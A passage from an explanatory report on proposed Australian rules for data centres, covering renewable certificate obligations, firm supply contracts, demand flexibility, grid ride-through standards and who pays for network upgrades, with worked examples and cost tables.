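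The AEMC would also count projects with contracts under the Capacity Investment Scheme (CIS), through which the federal government underwrites the income of new generation and storage. These contracts were part of the government's plan for the grid before Albanese announced the data centre standards. According to the Clean Energy Regulator, the first four CIS tenders included 12 GW of potential generation that had not reached a final investment decision. At capacity factors of 25 to 35 per cent, 12 GW would produce 26 to 37 TWh a year. AEMO's central forecast of electricity use by all data centres in 2036 falls within that range.

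Owners could therefore meet much of the obligation with certificates from projects the government had already chosen to support. If those projects were going to be built anyway, the certificates would add very little generation.

The AEMC replies that a CIS contract may not be enough to get a project built. It would count CIS projects that "would benefit from additional financial support from data centres". Recent figures give this some support. Only 2.1 GW of generation reached a final investment decision in 2025, the lowest in recent years, according to the Clean Energy Regulator. The regulator expected between 6 and 16 GW, including projects without CIS contracts, to reach that stage by the end of 2027. Such a wide range suggests that many projects are only marginally viable, and certificate income could allow some of them to go ahead.

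Whether the obligation leads to more renewable generation depends more on the total number of certificates data centres must buy than on the history of any one project. If new projects that would have gone ahead anyway can supply all the certificates, the price will stay low and nothing more will be built. Once the obligation exceeds that supply, data centre owners will have to bid for certificates from projects that need the revenue to go ahead.

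In its first years, the obligation may be too small to lead to more renewable generation than would be built anyway. Even 6 GW of new capacity, the low end of the regulator's range, would produce 13 to 18 TWh a year. In AEMO's central forecast, data centre consumption grows by about 10 TWh by 2030, and part of that growth will come from existing sites that the law may exempt. Some of the new wind and solar farms will already have sold their certificates to other buyers, and some may reach financial close too early to count. Even so, a low certificate price in the late 2020s would suggest that data centres were mostly buying generation that was already on its way.

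Parliament could make the test stricter without requiring proof that a data centre caused a project to be built. It could exclude CIS projects, count only part of their output, or raise the obligation as more of them went ahead. Each change would increase the price of certificates. The date used to judge financial close would also matter. If a project only had to be unfunded when the data centre owner signed a contract, new projects would keep becoming eligible. If the cut-off were the date the law began, developers ready to build earlier would have a reason to wait.

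A milestone test can also exclude a real benefit. Some existing wind and solar farms have to hold back output because the local network cannot carry it. A data centre next to one of them could use that energy, but the farm's certificates would not count towards the main obligation because the farm is not new.

### The dispute over which certificates should count

Hannam (2026) reported in *Giant loophole* that, by November 2026, renewable developers were divided over the best and cheapest way for data centres to bring their own renewables, especially over how the rules should treat the certificates. The decision affects what companies earn from farms they already own and whether they can finance new ones.

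Existing generators created a record 17.2 million LGCs in the first three months of 2026, 21 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Clean Energy Regulator. That is more than three times what all data centres in the NEM would need to match a year of their present consumption. If any renewable certificate counted, data centre owners could comply for years without causing any new renewable generation to be built.

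The AEMC wants to restrict the obligation to new generators. Energy-Storage.news' *Australia advances data centre energy policy on three fronts* described this as closing a loophole that would let data centres buy certificates from existing wind and solar farms. The Smart Energy Council similarly said that data centres must not "compete with households and businesses for our existing energy supply", as quoted in Energy-Storage.news' *Australia moves to legislate net-generator requirement for large-scale data centres*.

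The restriction would hurt companies that hold large numbers of LGCs. CORE Markets found that LGCs traded near multi-year lows for much of 2026 before rising sharply in June. In November, *The rise and fall of the LGC market* (Stella, 2026) argued that the decision on data centre standards would determine whether LGC prices kept some of their value or returned to a "death spiral". Many companies have both operating farms and planned projects, but a developer with many operating farms has reason to want LGCs included, while one with only planned projects would gain more from a rule that excludes LGCs.

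The Clean Energy Council, an industry body, would allow the older certificates, LGCs, "at most as a transitional step" while the REGO market develops. It acknowledges that LGCs would support new building only indirectly, because higher LGC prices would benefit old and new farms alike. LGCs also lack the information needed to match generation with a particular time or state. The council wants certificates to come from new projects.

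The Clean Energy Council also doubts that certificates alone will lead to enough new generation. Banks that lend to a wind farm want to know what the farm will earn over many years, but data centre owners can buy certificates one year at a time. The Council therefore proposes that owners commit to new renewable generation backed by storage, through investments or contracts lasting 15 to 20 years. Certificates would cover the variable part of the owners' demand and the years before the new projects start operating.

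The AEMC answers that owners and developers can include certificates in long contracts, as they did with LGCs under the Renewable Energy Target, and that this was enough to finance new generation. The comparison is only partly reassuring because Parliament set the size of that target in law, while demand from data centres depends on how fast they grow. A lender would probably prefer a signed contract to a forecast of certificate sales when demand is so uncertain. The AEMC lists how to make the scheme more attractive to lenders as one of its unresolved questions.

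Wind and solar developers earlier opposed state-owned Hydro Tasmania's push for REGO rules that could have brought large profits to decades-old hydro plants, according to Renew Economy's *Wind and solar developers warn of market crash*. The final scheme restricted participation by generators built before 1997, according to the Australian Energy Council. That restriction does not ensure that data centres match their electricity use with new generation, since most of Australia's wind and solar farms opened after 1997.

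*Why data centre greenwashing is about to explode*, a 2026 opinion article in The Point, argued that certificates helped finance expensive projects in the early 2010s but now "do almost nothing but mislead". This criticism is strong where buyers can choose from a large surplus of old certificates, but weaker where the law requires new generation and the obligation is large enough to raise certificate prices. Even then, a company whose certificates covered all its electricity use could not truthfully say that its servers ran only on renewable power.

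### Building first and adding renewables later

A strict rule is hard to meet from the first day because data centres are faster to build than new renewable generation. The Clean Energy Council estimates that the larger types of data centre take about 18 to 36 months to build. New renewable generation and the transmission lines to carry it typically take five to ten years or more to plan and deliver.

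Under the AEMC's suggested transition, owners would cover the gap with certificates from existing generators or by postponing their obligations through what it calls "make-good" provisions. They might also be able to save surplus certificates for later.

Postponement leaves the owner owing a large number of certificates. If the example facility postponed its whole first-year obligation, the certificates due at the end of the second year would equal a year's output from 400 MW of wind. It would need only 200 MW after that. No developer would build the extra capacity to serve one customer for one year, so the owner would have to buy surplus certificates from other new projects. Spreading the first year's certificates over the following five years would be easier, as it would need another 40 MW of wind during that time. The regulator would then have to make sure that an owner could not sell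 the site or go out of business before supplying the certificates it owed.

The bigger objection is that other customers would pay higher prices in the meantime. Williamson (2026), in *Letting data centres build first, catch up on renewables later*, reported in October that this sequence could add A$40 billion to power bills, and that data centres should pay that cost if governments allowed this sequence. When demand grows faster than supply, the grid uses more expensive generators more often, which raises wholesale electricity prices for everyone. An owner can make up for the missing renewable generation by surrendering extra certificates later, but this does not compensate other customers for their higher bills.

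The effect on each customer depends on how many years the A$40 billion covers. AEMO's forecasts imply total grid consumption of about 200 TWh in 2030. At that level, A$40 billion would add A$20 per MWh (2 cents per kilowatt-hour) if spread evenly over ten years, or A$100 per MWh if spread over two. A short delay seems unlikely to cause an increase as steep as A$100, so the estimate is more plausible as the cost of a gap lasting many years.

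*Getting the balance right*, prepared by the consultancy Baringa for the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a federal investment body, also modelled what would happen if new renewable supply did not match data centre growth. The Clean Energy Council reports that, in this case, wholesale prices in 2035 would be 26 per cent higher in New South Wales and 23 per cent higher in Victoria, and emissions from the NEM would be 14 per cent higher. Baringa expected Australia to have 2.2 to 3.2 GW of data centre capacity operating by 2035. AEMO now forecasts that data centres in the NEM will draw an average of 3.8 GW a year later, so the study may understate the problem.

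The Climate Council's *Clouded future* gives the same percentages for a scenario in which gas meets the new demand. It says matching the demand with additional renewables and storage would "almost entirely avoid" extra costs for households and other businesses. Both organisations' price figures match those of the same study, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The Monash Energy Institute's *Submission to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres Inquiry and Report consultation* (2026) estimated that the power system would cost an extra A$18.5 billion if data centres grew as forecast and could not adjust their demand. This is less than half of the A$40 billion, but the two estimates are compatible because they measure different costs. The Monash figure is the cost of building and running the grid. Bills can rise by more than that, since a higher wholesale price also increases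 the income of generators whose costs have not changed.

In December, Hannam (2026) reported in *Cost to data centres of BYO renewables is "negligible"* that two new studies had found a renewables mandate would add only marginal costs for developers, while household bills would rise by A$3 billion without one. If these findings are right, data centre owners could afford a strict obligation, but they still could not buy certificates from unfinished wind farms.

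The Clean Energy Council accepts a gradual start for this reason, even though its members would benefit from a tougher rule. Its proposal would let each owner choose how to combine long-term contracts with certificates during the transition, but require full matching with new generation by the end. The AEMC has not committed to full matching or decided how long the transition should last. A firm end date would at least limit how long other customers were exposed to higher prices.

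Making data centres pay for those higher prices, as Williamson's article suggests, would protect customers better than a deadline alone. But it would be harder to administer, because the regulator would have to estimate what electricity would have cost without the new data centres and divide the difference among their owners. A simpler charge on every megawatt-hour not yet matched with new generation would avoid that calculation, and the government could use the money to reduce bills. The charge would also give owners a reason to sign contracts with new wind and solar farms before their data centres opened.

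## Backing up supply and cutting demand when the grid is short

Data centres would settle their certificates once a year, but supply and demand on the grid have to balance at every moment. On a still July evening, the example facility draws its usual 70 MW. The 280 MW of solar that matches its yearly consumption produces nothing after dark. If the owner had chosen 200 MW of wind instead, and it was running at 5 per cent of capacity, it would supply 10 MW. Other power stations would have to provide the remaining 60 MW, when many other wind farms would probably be producing little too.

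The AEMC's second recommendation would therefore require data centre owners to arrange firm capacity as well as certificates. When it announced its advice, the AEMC (2026) also gave price as a reason, because a large new load can "tip the supply-demand balance" and raise wholesale prices for everyone, even if nobody loses power.

### The firm contract obligation

The AEMC calls this duty a "data centre contract obligation". It draws on the Retailer Reliability Obligation, which requires electricity retailers to hold contracts when forecasts show a shortage. The data centre version would apply continuously.

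Before a data centre's first year of operation, its owner would estimate its load and show the AER that it has enough firm contracts to cover a set proportion of that load. The AER would use a "firmness factor" to discount each contract according to how reliably it provides supply. A contract with a wind or solar farm would have a low factor. Part of the cover would have to come from new generators or storage. The AER would repeat the check every one to three years.

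The owner has to show these contracts in advance because capacity cannot be added after it was needed. The amount of cover therefore depends on the owner's load forecast. An owner that underestimated its load would buy too little cover, at least until growth triggered a reassessment. One that expected 70 MW in its first year and drew only 20 MW would pay for far more than it needed. The AEMC recognises that the obligation could lead to too much contracting, and it has not settled how owners should make their forecasts.

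The AEMC suggests that the AER also consider location when setting the discount. Transmission lines between states can carry limited power, so a generator in Queensland may be unable to help Sydney during a shortage. Considering location would give owners a reason to contract with generators in their own state.

Emergency generators that don't participate in the electricity market would receive less credit or none. Nearly every data centre has backup generators, so giving them full credit would let owners comply without adding to the grid's supply.

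State governments could help decide what share of a data centre's load its owner must cover, and the AEMC would let them opt out. Larger data centres might have to cover more. The AEMC also suggests the AER could favour longer contracts, which would do more to help developers finance new plant.

### Caps, swaps and battery contracts

Most of the contracts an owner could use are financial. They are tied to the spot price, the wholesale electricity price that changes every few minutes:

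- **Swap:** the two sides fix a price for an agreed amount of electricity, and one pays the other the difference between that price and the spot price.
- **Cap:** the buyer pays a fee, and the seller pays the buyer whatever part of the spot price exceeds a limit, often A$300 per MWh.
- **Virtual tolling agreement:** the data centre pays a battery's owner a regular fee in return for the income from an agreed pattern of charging and discharging.

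Each of these contracts gives the seller a reason to have supply ready, though none delivers power to particular servers. If the spot price reaches A$5,000 per MWh for an hour, the seller of a 70 MW cap owes the buyer A$329,000 (70 × A$4,700). A seller with a gas turbine or a charged battery can earn that money from the market by running it, but still has to pay if its plant breaks down.

The AEMC says a data centre owner could not rely on exchange-traded caps alone, because the buyer cannot link them to a particular new generator. It also distinguishes between two kinds of contract with a wind or solar farm. Under a "run-of-plant" agreement, the data centre buys whatever the farm produces, so the contract offers little firm cover. Under a fixed-volume swap, the farm's owner has to cover the calm or dark hours, perhaps by buying caps or using a battery. If the swap includes certificates,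 the data centre can count it towards both its renewable and its firming obligations.

### A worked example

Suppose the AER requires the example facility to cover 100 MW, the full size of its connection. The owner has contracted 280 MW of new solar and a new 50 MW battery. The discount factors below are invented because the AER has not set any for data centres.

| | Size (MW) | Invented factor | Counts as (MW) |
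|---|---|---|---|
| Solar contract | 280 | 10% | 28 |
| Battery contract | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Total firm cover | | | 68 |
| Shortfall against 100 MW | | | 32 |
| Shortfall if the owner agrees to cut 12 MW on request | | | 20 |

The owner could fill the last 20 MW with caps, another battery or a share in a gas turbine. If the rules required 60 MW from new assets, the solar farm and battery would already provide it, so the owner could use exchange-traded caps for the last 20 MW. If the rules required 80 MW, at least 12 MW of that 20 MW would have to come from new plant.

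The result depends heavily on how much demand the AER asks the owner to cover. If the requirement were the facility's average draw of 70 MW, the same contracts would fall only 2 MW short, and the agreed cut in demand would more than make up the shortfall. The AEMC lists the level of the requirement as an unresolved question.

The 10 per cent discount factor for solar is too high on a July evening, when the farm produces nothing. With a factor of zero, the owner would still be 48 MW short after agreeing to the cut. The right factor for a battery depends on how long the shortage lasts. If the 50 MW battery can run at full power for four hours, it stores 200 MWh. Over a five-hour shortage it can supply an average of 40 MW, which matches the 80 per cent factor, but over ten hours it can supply an average of only 20 MW.

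The AEMC expects the obligation to have little effect on data centre investment overall, because most owners already contract for their power or pay a retailer to manage the price risk. It warns, however, that the extra paperwork could discourage retailers from serving data centres. Its estimate seems more convincing for owners who can count existing contracts towards the obligation than for those who must pay for a lot of new capacity.

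### Whether gas should count

The AEMC would let owners choose among firming technologies, though ministers could exclude some. One option is open-cycle gas turbines, which start quickly but use fuel inefficiently, so they suit short periods of high prices.

Gas is most useful in a long calm spell, because a gas turbine can keep running as long as it has fuel. The example facility would use 5,040 MWh over three days (70 MW × 72 hours), while its battery holds 200 MWh. The owner could recharge the battery between evenings only if the grid had power to spare.

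Using gas for firming would not remove the renewable obligation under the AEMC's plan, because gas earns no renewable certificates. The effect on emissions would depend mainly on how many hours the turbines ran. If a 20 MW turbine filled the gap in the worked example and ran for 100 hours a year, it would generate 2,000 MWh, or 0.3 per cent of the facility's consumption. If it ran for 4,000 hours, it would generate 80,000 MWh, or 13 per cent. The firming obligation is set in megawatts of capacity, so it would not by itself limit how long the turbines ran.

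Gordon and Runciman (2026) warned in *The data centre black hole that could swallow Labor's gas reservation policy* that data centre demand could derail the federal government's plan to reserve gas for Australian customers. A turbine that ran only in rare shortages would use little gas over a year, but it might need that gas on cold evenings when households also use a lot for heating. Data centres that relied on gas for much of their supply would be a larger threat to the policy.

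Noroozenijad (2026), in *Australia's backdown on data centres*, wrote that the government's retreat in August would let data centres use energy from coal and gas. The Climate Council has also warned that meeting the new demand with gas would raise power prices and emissions. These objections concern gas as a regular source of power, so they are weaker against turbines that run for a few hours in an emergency.

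Some state governments are more willing to accept gas backup. Hannam (2026), in *Energy minister for Australia's most renewable state says he's "absolutely fine"*, reported in November that the minister accepted data centres backed by gas. The article described this as another state possibly departing from the federal plan for new data centres to use only new renewable energy. However, a state could accept gas as backup and still require owners to match all their consumption with new wind and solar.

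### What happens to an owner that stays short

Under the AEMC's proposal, the AER would first give an owner without enough firm contracts a chance to fix the shortfall. An owner that still fell short would face the civil penalty, and its data centre would go on the early disconnection list. When supply runs short and AEMO has to order "load shedding", it tells network companies to cut off some customers to keep the rest of the system running. Data centres on the list would be among the first disconnected.

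Disconnecting the example facility early would free 70 MW for homes and businesses that had no part in the shortfall. A large data centre with its own connection would probably also be easier to cut off than many small customers across a suburb.

The threat of load shedding may be a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because shortages severe enough to require it may be rare, and backup generators should keep the servers running through a short one. An owner might decide that a few hours on diesel cost less than years of firm contracts. The financial penalty would therefore have to provide much of the deterrence, and the AEMC has not proposed an amount.

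Disconnection could also harm people outside the data centre, because some sites run services for banks, hospitals, telephone networks and government agencies. If the backup supply failed, people who use those services would suffer because the data centre's owner had not bought enough cover. Ministers may have to decide whether such sites can go on the list or should only face a larger financial penalty.

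### Registering with AEMO

The AEMC's third recommendation would require data centres above a certain size to register with AEMO. At present, AEMO may see the total demand in an area without knowing how much comes from one data centre or how that site's demand is about to change. AEMO can manage a sudden change of 70 MW much more easily with live data and some warning.

The owner would choose a registration category, install equipment that sends live data to AEMO, apply, and pay a fee. AEMO would then review the application. The AEMC wants lighter requirements than those for large power stations. A registered data centre could still buy electricity through a retailer and would not have to offer cuts in demand to the market.

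Registration would also make the firming obligation easier to enforce, because market rules can impose duties on registered participants. The AEMC sees value in requiring these data centres to follow AEMO's directions when the power system is in danger. An owner that chose not to trade its flexibility in the market could then still have to reduce its load in an emergency.

AEMO's own rule request from July overlaps with this, including on near-real-time management of demand and better handling of power system events. AEMO is separately designing a Market Visibility Framework for equipment that responds to electricity prices, with final advice to ministers due in December 2026. The AEMC wants the schemes to fit together. Otherwise, one data centre might have to report much of the same information in several ways.

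Mallesons reported that the registration and connection reforms would take 24 to 36 months once governments had finished developing them. The AEMC's timetable for the firming obligation is similar, with 12 to 18 months to make the rules and another 12 to 18 months for AEMO and the AER to implement them.

### Bowen's October proposal

According to PV Tech, energy ministers planned in July to consider rule requests in September. These would make data centres show they could offset their demand with new renewables, "adequate firming, and demand flexibility". Bowen made his proposal on firm power in October. Hannam reported that data centres without enough firm power could be switched off, and that the changes could force data centres to power down to help keep the grid stable.

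The threat to disconnect sites that lack firm power is close to the AEMC's July advice. Forcing data centres to power down could be a larger change. The AEMC rejected a general requirement to offer flexible demand, though it supported emergency directions from AEMO. Bowen's rule would fit that advice fairly well if it applied only to owners short of firm contracts, or only in emergencies, but it would go well beyond the advice if it could be used to order routine cuts at data centres with enough firm contracts.

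As of December 2026, this is a proposal and does not bind any data centre. On the AEMC's July timetable, a request made at the end of October would lead to a rule between late 2027 and early 2028, which would take effect between late 2028 and late 2029. The rule may not apply to data centres that connect before then, since the AEMC advises against retrospective obligations.

### What operators can cut or shift

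The AEMC recommends incentives for data centres to cut demand, although Albanese's promise that they would "reduce power when needed" sounds like a duty. An owner that can reduce its power use would need fewer firm contracts and might get a faster grid connection. It could also save money by using less when the spot price is high. The AEMC argues that a general mandate would be hard to design and enforce because data centres differ so much in what they can do.

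Hyperscale companies have the most room to delay computing until the evening peak has passed. But delaying even flexible jobs such as AI training leaves expensive chips idle, and the customer or research team gets its results later.

A data centre can draw less from the grid without switching anything off. The owner of the example facility could cut its grid demand by 12 MW for four hours by using a battery that delivers 48 MWh. Co-location providers object that their tenants control the servers, which is a good reason not to make providers pause computing on demand. Providers could still offer cheaper rent to tenants who agree to reduce their computing when asked.

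Backup generators can also cut the draw from the grid, but planning conditions often restrict how long operators can run them. Diesel generators also cause noise and local air pollution. Batteries avoid those problems but have to recharge afterwards. If many data centres recharge as soon as the evening peak ends, they could create a second peak.

The regulator would need to check that promised cuts are real. A site that has agreed to cut 12 MW cannot do so if it is drawing only 10 MW when the request comes, and a cut gives the grid no extra help if the site was about to reduce its load anyway. Live data from registration would help, but the rules would still need a way to estimate what the site would have drawn without the request. The AEMC has not decided how much credit owners should get for flexible demand or on-site batteries.

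Incentives seem a reasonable start, because some owners have little control over the computing at their sites. But any owner could decline, so the government could not count on a particular amount of flexibility. To make Albanese's promise a duty for every large site, ministers could require each one to draw modestly less power from the grid and let its owner choose how. The requirement would have to allow for the cost of batteries and for operators that cannot run their generators for long.

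### Staying connected through a voltage dip

Data centres can also endanger the grid by suddenly drawing less power. When lightning or a damaged line causes a fault, the voltage can dip for a fraction of a second. Data centres' protection systems detect the dip and switch the servers to batteries. This is sensible for each site, but if many sites do it at once, the grid suddenly has more generation than demand, which can push up frequency and voltage and make the original disturbance worse.

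In Virginia in July 2024, 60 data centres drawing 1,500 MW disconnected at the same time. The investigation found that their protection systems counted faults and disconnected the sites when too many occurred within a set period, as iTnews' *AEMC draws up electricity rules for data centres in AI boom* reported. Because the sites shared this design, a series of faults disconnected them all, although each site could have survived any one of the faults.

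The Virginia loss was about two and a half times the average draw of all the data centres in the NEM today, but Australia could soon have the same problem. At the industry's present utilisation of 27 per cent, the 8 GW that Transgrid was discussing for Western Sydney would draw about 2.2 GW, more than was lost in Virginia. The sites would be close enough together for one fault to affect many of them.

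AEMO asked for new technical standards in April 2024, three months before the Virginia event, according to the AEMC's *Consultation paper* (2025). The AEMC's draft standards of March 2026 include "ride-through" requirements for large loads. Data centres would have to stay connected during certain voltage and frequency disturbances and return to their earlier consumption within set times, according to w.media's *Australia moves to tighten grid rules for data centres*. The second requirement matters because a site can stay connected while its servers run on batteries, and the grid still loses that demand.

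The AEMC's *Access Standards Package 2* (2026) compares these requirements with those that already apply to generators. It argues that without them, consumers generally would bear costs that should fall on the parties causing the harm. Operators have reasons to be wary. They install the protection to keep expensive equipment safe, but Renew Economy's *Data centres told to "ride through" grid faults* reported that under the draft they could no longer disconnect for that reason during such disturbances.

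The size limits may miss some sites that pose a risk to the grid. The Virginia sites drew an average of 25 MW each, below the AEMC's proposed 30 MW threshold for a large load. Connection sizes are usually bigger than actual use, so some similar sites in Australia would still exceed the limit. The draft also allows the standards to apply to smaller sites when their combined load affects the system. Network companies would need to use that provision early, because a cluster of small data centres with the same protection settings can disrupt the grid as much as a single large one.

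The standards apply to companies seeking a grid connection, so existing data centres would not automatically have to change their equipment. The AEMC (2026) took comments on the draft until 7 May and scheduled its final decision for late October 2026. AEMO has been preparing interim guidelines for use until the final rule takes effect. Developers already ordering equipment have good reason to follow the draft, since changing protection systems after a data centre opens would probably cost more and could interrupt service to its customers.

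## Where data centres are built and who pays for the grid

A new data centre needs its own grid connection and enough spare capacity on the shared lines and substations. Its owner already pays for the connection, up to the edge of the shared network. In the shared network, high-voltage transmission lines carry power across the state, and for many sites a local distribution network carries it the rest of the way. If another 100 MW of demand on a hot afternoon would overload a line or transformer, the network company has to build more capacity.

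That work may be far from the site. In a letter to developers dated 20 August 2026, *Update on network capacity and connection pathway for data centres*, Transgrid explained that large new loads in one part of the Sydney basin affect capacity across the whole basin.

### How the cost reaches households

When a network company upgrades the shared grid, it normally adds the cost to its "regulated asset base", the pool of investment it recovers from all its customers over many years through the network charges in their bills. A data centre pays network charges too, but they depend mostly on how much electricity it uses. Suppose, using invented figures, that an upgrade for the example facility costs A$16 million a year to pay off, and that the facility would contribute A$10 million of that at its normal load.

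| What happens | Data centre pays a year | Other customers pay a year |
|---|---|---|
| It draws 70 MW as planned | A$10 million | A$6 million |
| It draws only 20 MW | A$2.9 million | A$13.1 million |
| It never opens | Nothing | A$16 million |

In the last case the upgrade is a "stranded asset", one the network company has built but nobody needs. Bowen's rule-change document, *Improving cost recovery arrangements in the National Electricity Market*, argues that data centres carry more of this risk than older large loads such as smelters, because data centre developers reserve very large amounts of capacity and offer little certainty about using it. The New South Wales government has found that some data centres take more than a decade to fill and reach only 50 to 60 per cent of their rated capacity, according to Mallesons' *Another big day for data centres…in NSW* (2026).

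New customers help pay for the existing network, so problems arise mainly when the grid has no spare capacity. Besides Sydney Ring South, Bowen mentions the A$3.7 billion New England renewable energy zone, which may also have to start earlier. In Victoria, AEMO has received enquiries for more than 18 GW of large loads, mostly data centres around Melbourne, though it expects many of these enquiries to lapse.

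The industry often says that it pays all its connection costs. Dylan McConnell, an energy analyst at the University of New South Wales, told Hannam that by planning an extra upgrade fee, the state was acknowledging that claims of paying for the necessary upgrades "have never been true". *Appendix 2 NSW DNSP Submission to NSW Parliamentary Inquiry into Data Centres*, from the state's distribution companies, says that data centres must already pay the full cost of connecting to their networks. Both accounts can be right, because the distributors were describing local networks. Bowen thinks the rules for local upgrades work reasonably well and that the urgent problem is the transmission grid that supplies the local networks.

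### Charges for upgrades

Bowen's two requests came from a review that energy ministers ordered in December 2025. One covers four gaps in the market's rules that he thinks the AEMC could settle fairly quickly, and the other covers three harder ones, but he would like the AEMC to consider both requests together. When the requests became public on 5 August 2026, the AEMC listed them as pending and had not begun its formal process. On the usual timetable, a decision was unlikely before February 2027.

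Three of the gaps concern transmission upgrades. Some applicants for a distribution connection must negotiate "in good faith" over the transmission costs they cause, but the rule does not cover data centres. Bowen doubts that extending it to them would achieve much. Distributors compete for large customers, so they have little reason to charge the full cost when other customers can end up paying the rest. He wants distributors to include the cost of transmission upgrades in a data centre's connection charge and to collect more if the work runs over budget.

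A data centre that connects directly to the transmission grid negotiates its contribution with the transmission company. The price can fall between the cost the company would avoid by not serving the site and the cost of serving that site alone. Bowen suggests that the AER publish a guideline, possibly with standard rates per megawatt or per kilometre of line.

Developers can also volunteer to pay for a shared upgrade under the present rules, but they rarely do, because the first developer pays for everything and later arrivals may use the new capacity for free. Bowen points to an existing remedy for local connections, which lets a customer get some of its money back if others start using the equipment within seven years. If the example facility's owner paid A$60 million for an upgrade and an identical data centre joined in the third year, splitting the cost equally would return A$30 million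 to the owner.

Even with clear rules, someone has to decide which data centre caused which upgrade. Mallesons' *Who pays for the grid?* predicts that this will take further work. If eight data centres connect to a power line over five years and the eighth overloads it, charging only the eighth would be arbitrary. A standard rate per megawatt avoids having to assign responsibility, but it charges some developers more than their projects cost the grid and others less.

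### Deposits and stranded assets

Network companies can already choose to ask a data centre for a prepayment or a bank guarantee, in which a bank promises to pay if the owner does not. Bowen would make such security compulsory for connections above a certain size or cost. He prefers cash and guarantees because the network company can collect the money without going to court. If the company does have to sue, he wants the rules to require it to do so before it can recover the money from other customers.

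Ohio offers some evidence that this works. Bowen cites a report by the association of American utility regulators, which found that stronger financial requirements there halved the queue of connection applications. This is consistent with many applications having been speculative, but it doesn't show how many serious developers also left.

If deposits fall short, a network company can currently recover its money by moving equipment built for one customer into the regulated asset base, provided the equipment will serve others, its cost is still outstanding and the AER agrees. Bowen wants to restrict these transfers. The company would then bear more of the loss from a failed project, which would give it a strong reason to demand enough security at the start. Mallesons expects networks to ask for security that covers the full charges.

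In *Data centres can power Australia's AI future without increasing household bills* (2026), Energy Networks Australia, the network companies' industry body, welcomed the principle that data centres should pay the costs they create. Its members may be less comfortable with the detail, since Bowen accepts that some of the risk may stay with them.

### Connection data and state levies

Transmission companies publish a register of large generators, but no equivalent exists for large loads. Bowen wants AEMO to run a public register of every existing and proposed load of 5 MW or more. It would list the developer, the site, the capacity requested, the expected speed of growth and the stage each application has reached. A site with several connections would count as one load, so a developer could not keep it off the register by splitting the connection.

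The register should help planners spot a developer that has applied in several places for the same project. It will be less useful where rival developers are competing for the same customer because, as Mallesons notes, it would not cover the data centres' customers.

The remaining gap is in state levies. New South Wales, for example, funds its renewable energy roadmap and its Climate Change Fund partly through charges that distributors collect, so data centres connected directly to the transmission grid pay nothing towards either. That gives developers a reason to choose a transmission connection even when a local one would be cheaper to build. Bowen would let states collect the levies from data centres on either network, and he wants the charge to reflect the capacity a data centre has requested as well as its use. If the charge depended only on use, a site that reserved 100 MW and drew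 20 MW in its first year would pay very little.

### The New South Wales fee and bond

The New South Wales government is preparing its own charges while the AEMC considers Bowen's. The bill it introduced on 5 August would let the state's energy minister control which large loads may use particular parts of the grid. On 17 August it published a consultation paper with ten more detailed proposals, along with guidelines for assessing data centre projects. The bill applies from 5 MW, though regulations could raise that threshold. The government plans to apply the ten proposals from 15 MW, just above the average connection of today's data centres.

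The two main charges are an entry bond, which the developer pays with the connection application, and a "Major Network Upgrade Fee", which it pays just before signing the connection agreement. The table shows both charges for the example facility and for the largest project in the state's planning system, a 1,200 MW data centre. Hannam reported that this data centre's rated capacity would be 25 per cent larger than the Tomago aluminium smelter's.

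| Charge | Rate per MW | Example facility (100 MW) | 1,200 MW project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry bond | A$30,000 | A$3 million | A$36 million |
| Upgrade fee, Sydney–Newcastle–Wollongong | A$200,000 | A$20 million | A$240 million |
| Upgrade fee, rest of the state | A$100,000 | A$10 million | A$120 million |

The fee comes on top of existing network charges. Spread over ten years of normal use, and ignoring interest, the A$20 million fee adds about A$3.30 to each megawatt-hour the example facility draws. The fee applies only to capacity that the owner requires at all times. If the owner agreed to do without 12 MW at peak times, the fee would fall to A$17.6 million.

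The bond is lower than the US$50,000 per megawatt that Texas requires, which was one of the benchmarks for setting the rate. It may also deter fewer duplicate applications than its size suggests. According to Mallesons, a developer forfeits the bond if it withholds information, loses touch with the network company or negotiates in bad faith. A developer could apply for the same project in three places, respond promptly to all correspondence and then withdraw two of the applications. It would have A$9 million tied up for a while but might not lose any of the money.

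Other proposals deal with developers that reserve capacity and leave it idle. Each connection agreement would include a yearly demand profile, with penalties for exceeding it. An owner that stayed far below the profile for perhaps three years could lose the unused capacity. Owners would also have to guarantee payment for the capacity they reserve, for instance through ten years of minimum charges. Transgrid has pressed for similar "take-or-pay" agreements, along with application and exit fees, according to w.media's *Transgrid pushes “use it or pay for it” rule*.

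The guidelines also set a more specific renewable energy requirement than anything in the federal plan. From its fourth year, a data centre must have contracts for new renewable generation in the state equal to its average demand. The contracts must last at least ten years, and at least 40 per cent of the energy must come from wind. They must also include storage equal to a quarter of the generating capacity, able to run at full power for four hours. At the capacity factors used earlier, the example facility could comply with 80 MW of wind, 168 MW of solar and a 62 MW battery holding 248 MWh.

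Developers that address the guidelines get faster planning, including a 75-day assessment, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth. Under the consultation paper, the network company would reduce the capacity available to a site if its owner broke its renewable commitments and did not fix the problem. New South Wales could therefore enforce something close to Albanese's net generator promise before any federal Act exists. The state government has said it may let its own rules lapse once national ones make them unnecessary.

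The guidelines are finished policy, but the bond and the fee depend on regulations that the government planned to make by the end of 2026. The bill could become law quickly, since a 2025 amendment to the same Act took eight days from introduction to royal assent. During the consultation, from 17 August to 14 September, Infrastructure NSW's *Data centres* (2026) still described the current bill as introduced. It also lists a separate review of what data centres should pay for water.

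### Who gets Sydney's remaining capacity

In Sydney, grid capacity is a problem as well as money. Hannam reported that data centres were seeking 28 GW of connections across New South Wales in July 2026, with 13 GW in advanced discussions. Transgrid has signed agreements for about 1.5 GW in Western Sydney, which nearly fills the existing transmission network. It estimates that upgrades could release up to 2 GW more across the Sydney basin. These would include a new 500-kilovolt substation at South Creek and new lines from there to Sydney West. Together, that is at most about 3.5 GW, less than half of the 8 GW that Bowen said Transgrid was in advanced talks to connect.

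Transgrid will give the new capacity to the developers that sign first, and those developers will share the cost of the upgrades. This rewards developers that are ready to spend money, which is a fair test of whether a project is real. This method does not account for how much water a project would use or how far it could cut its demand in an emergency.

The access scheme in the state's bill would allow the government to make data centres compete for a limited amount of capacity, probably by tender. It borrows from renewable energy zones, where the government decides which wind and solar projects may connect and on what terms. The government could favour data centres that offered better efficiency, more flexible demand or higher fees, and those selected would have to meet their commitments to keep their access.

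Transgrid told developers in August that the remaining capacity could be taken "within the coming months", but the government plans to consult on an access scheme until the middle of 2027. By the time the minister could run a tender, Sydney may have little capacity left to allocate until further large projects are ready. The scheme would be more useful for capacity that depends on lines not yet built, such as the Hunter Transmission Project.

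### Building where the grid has room

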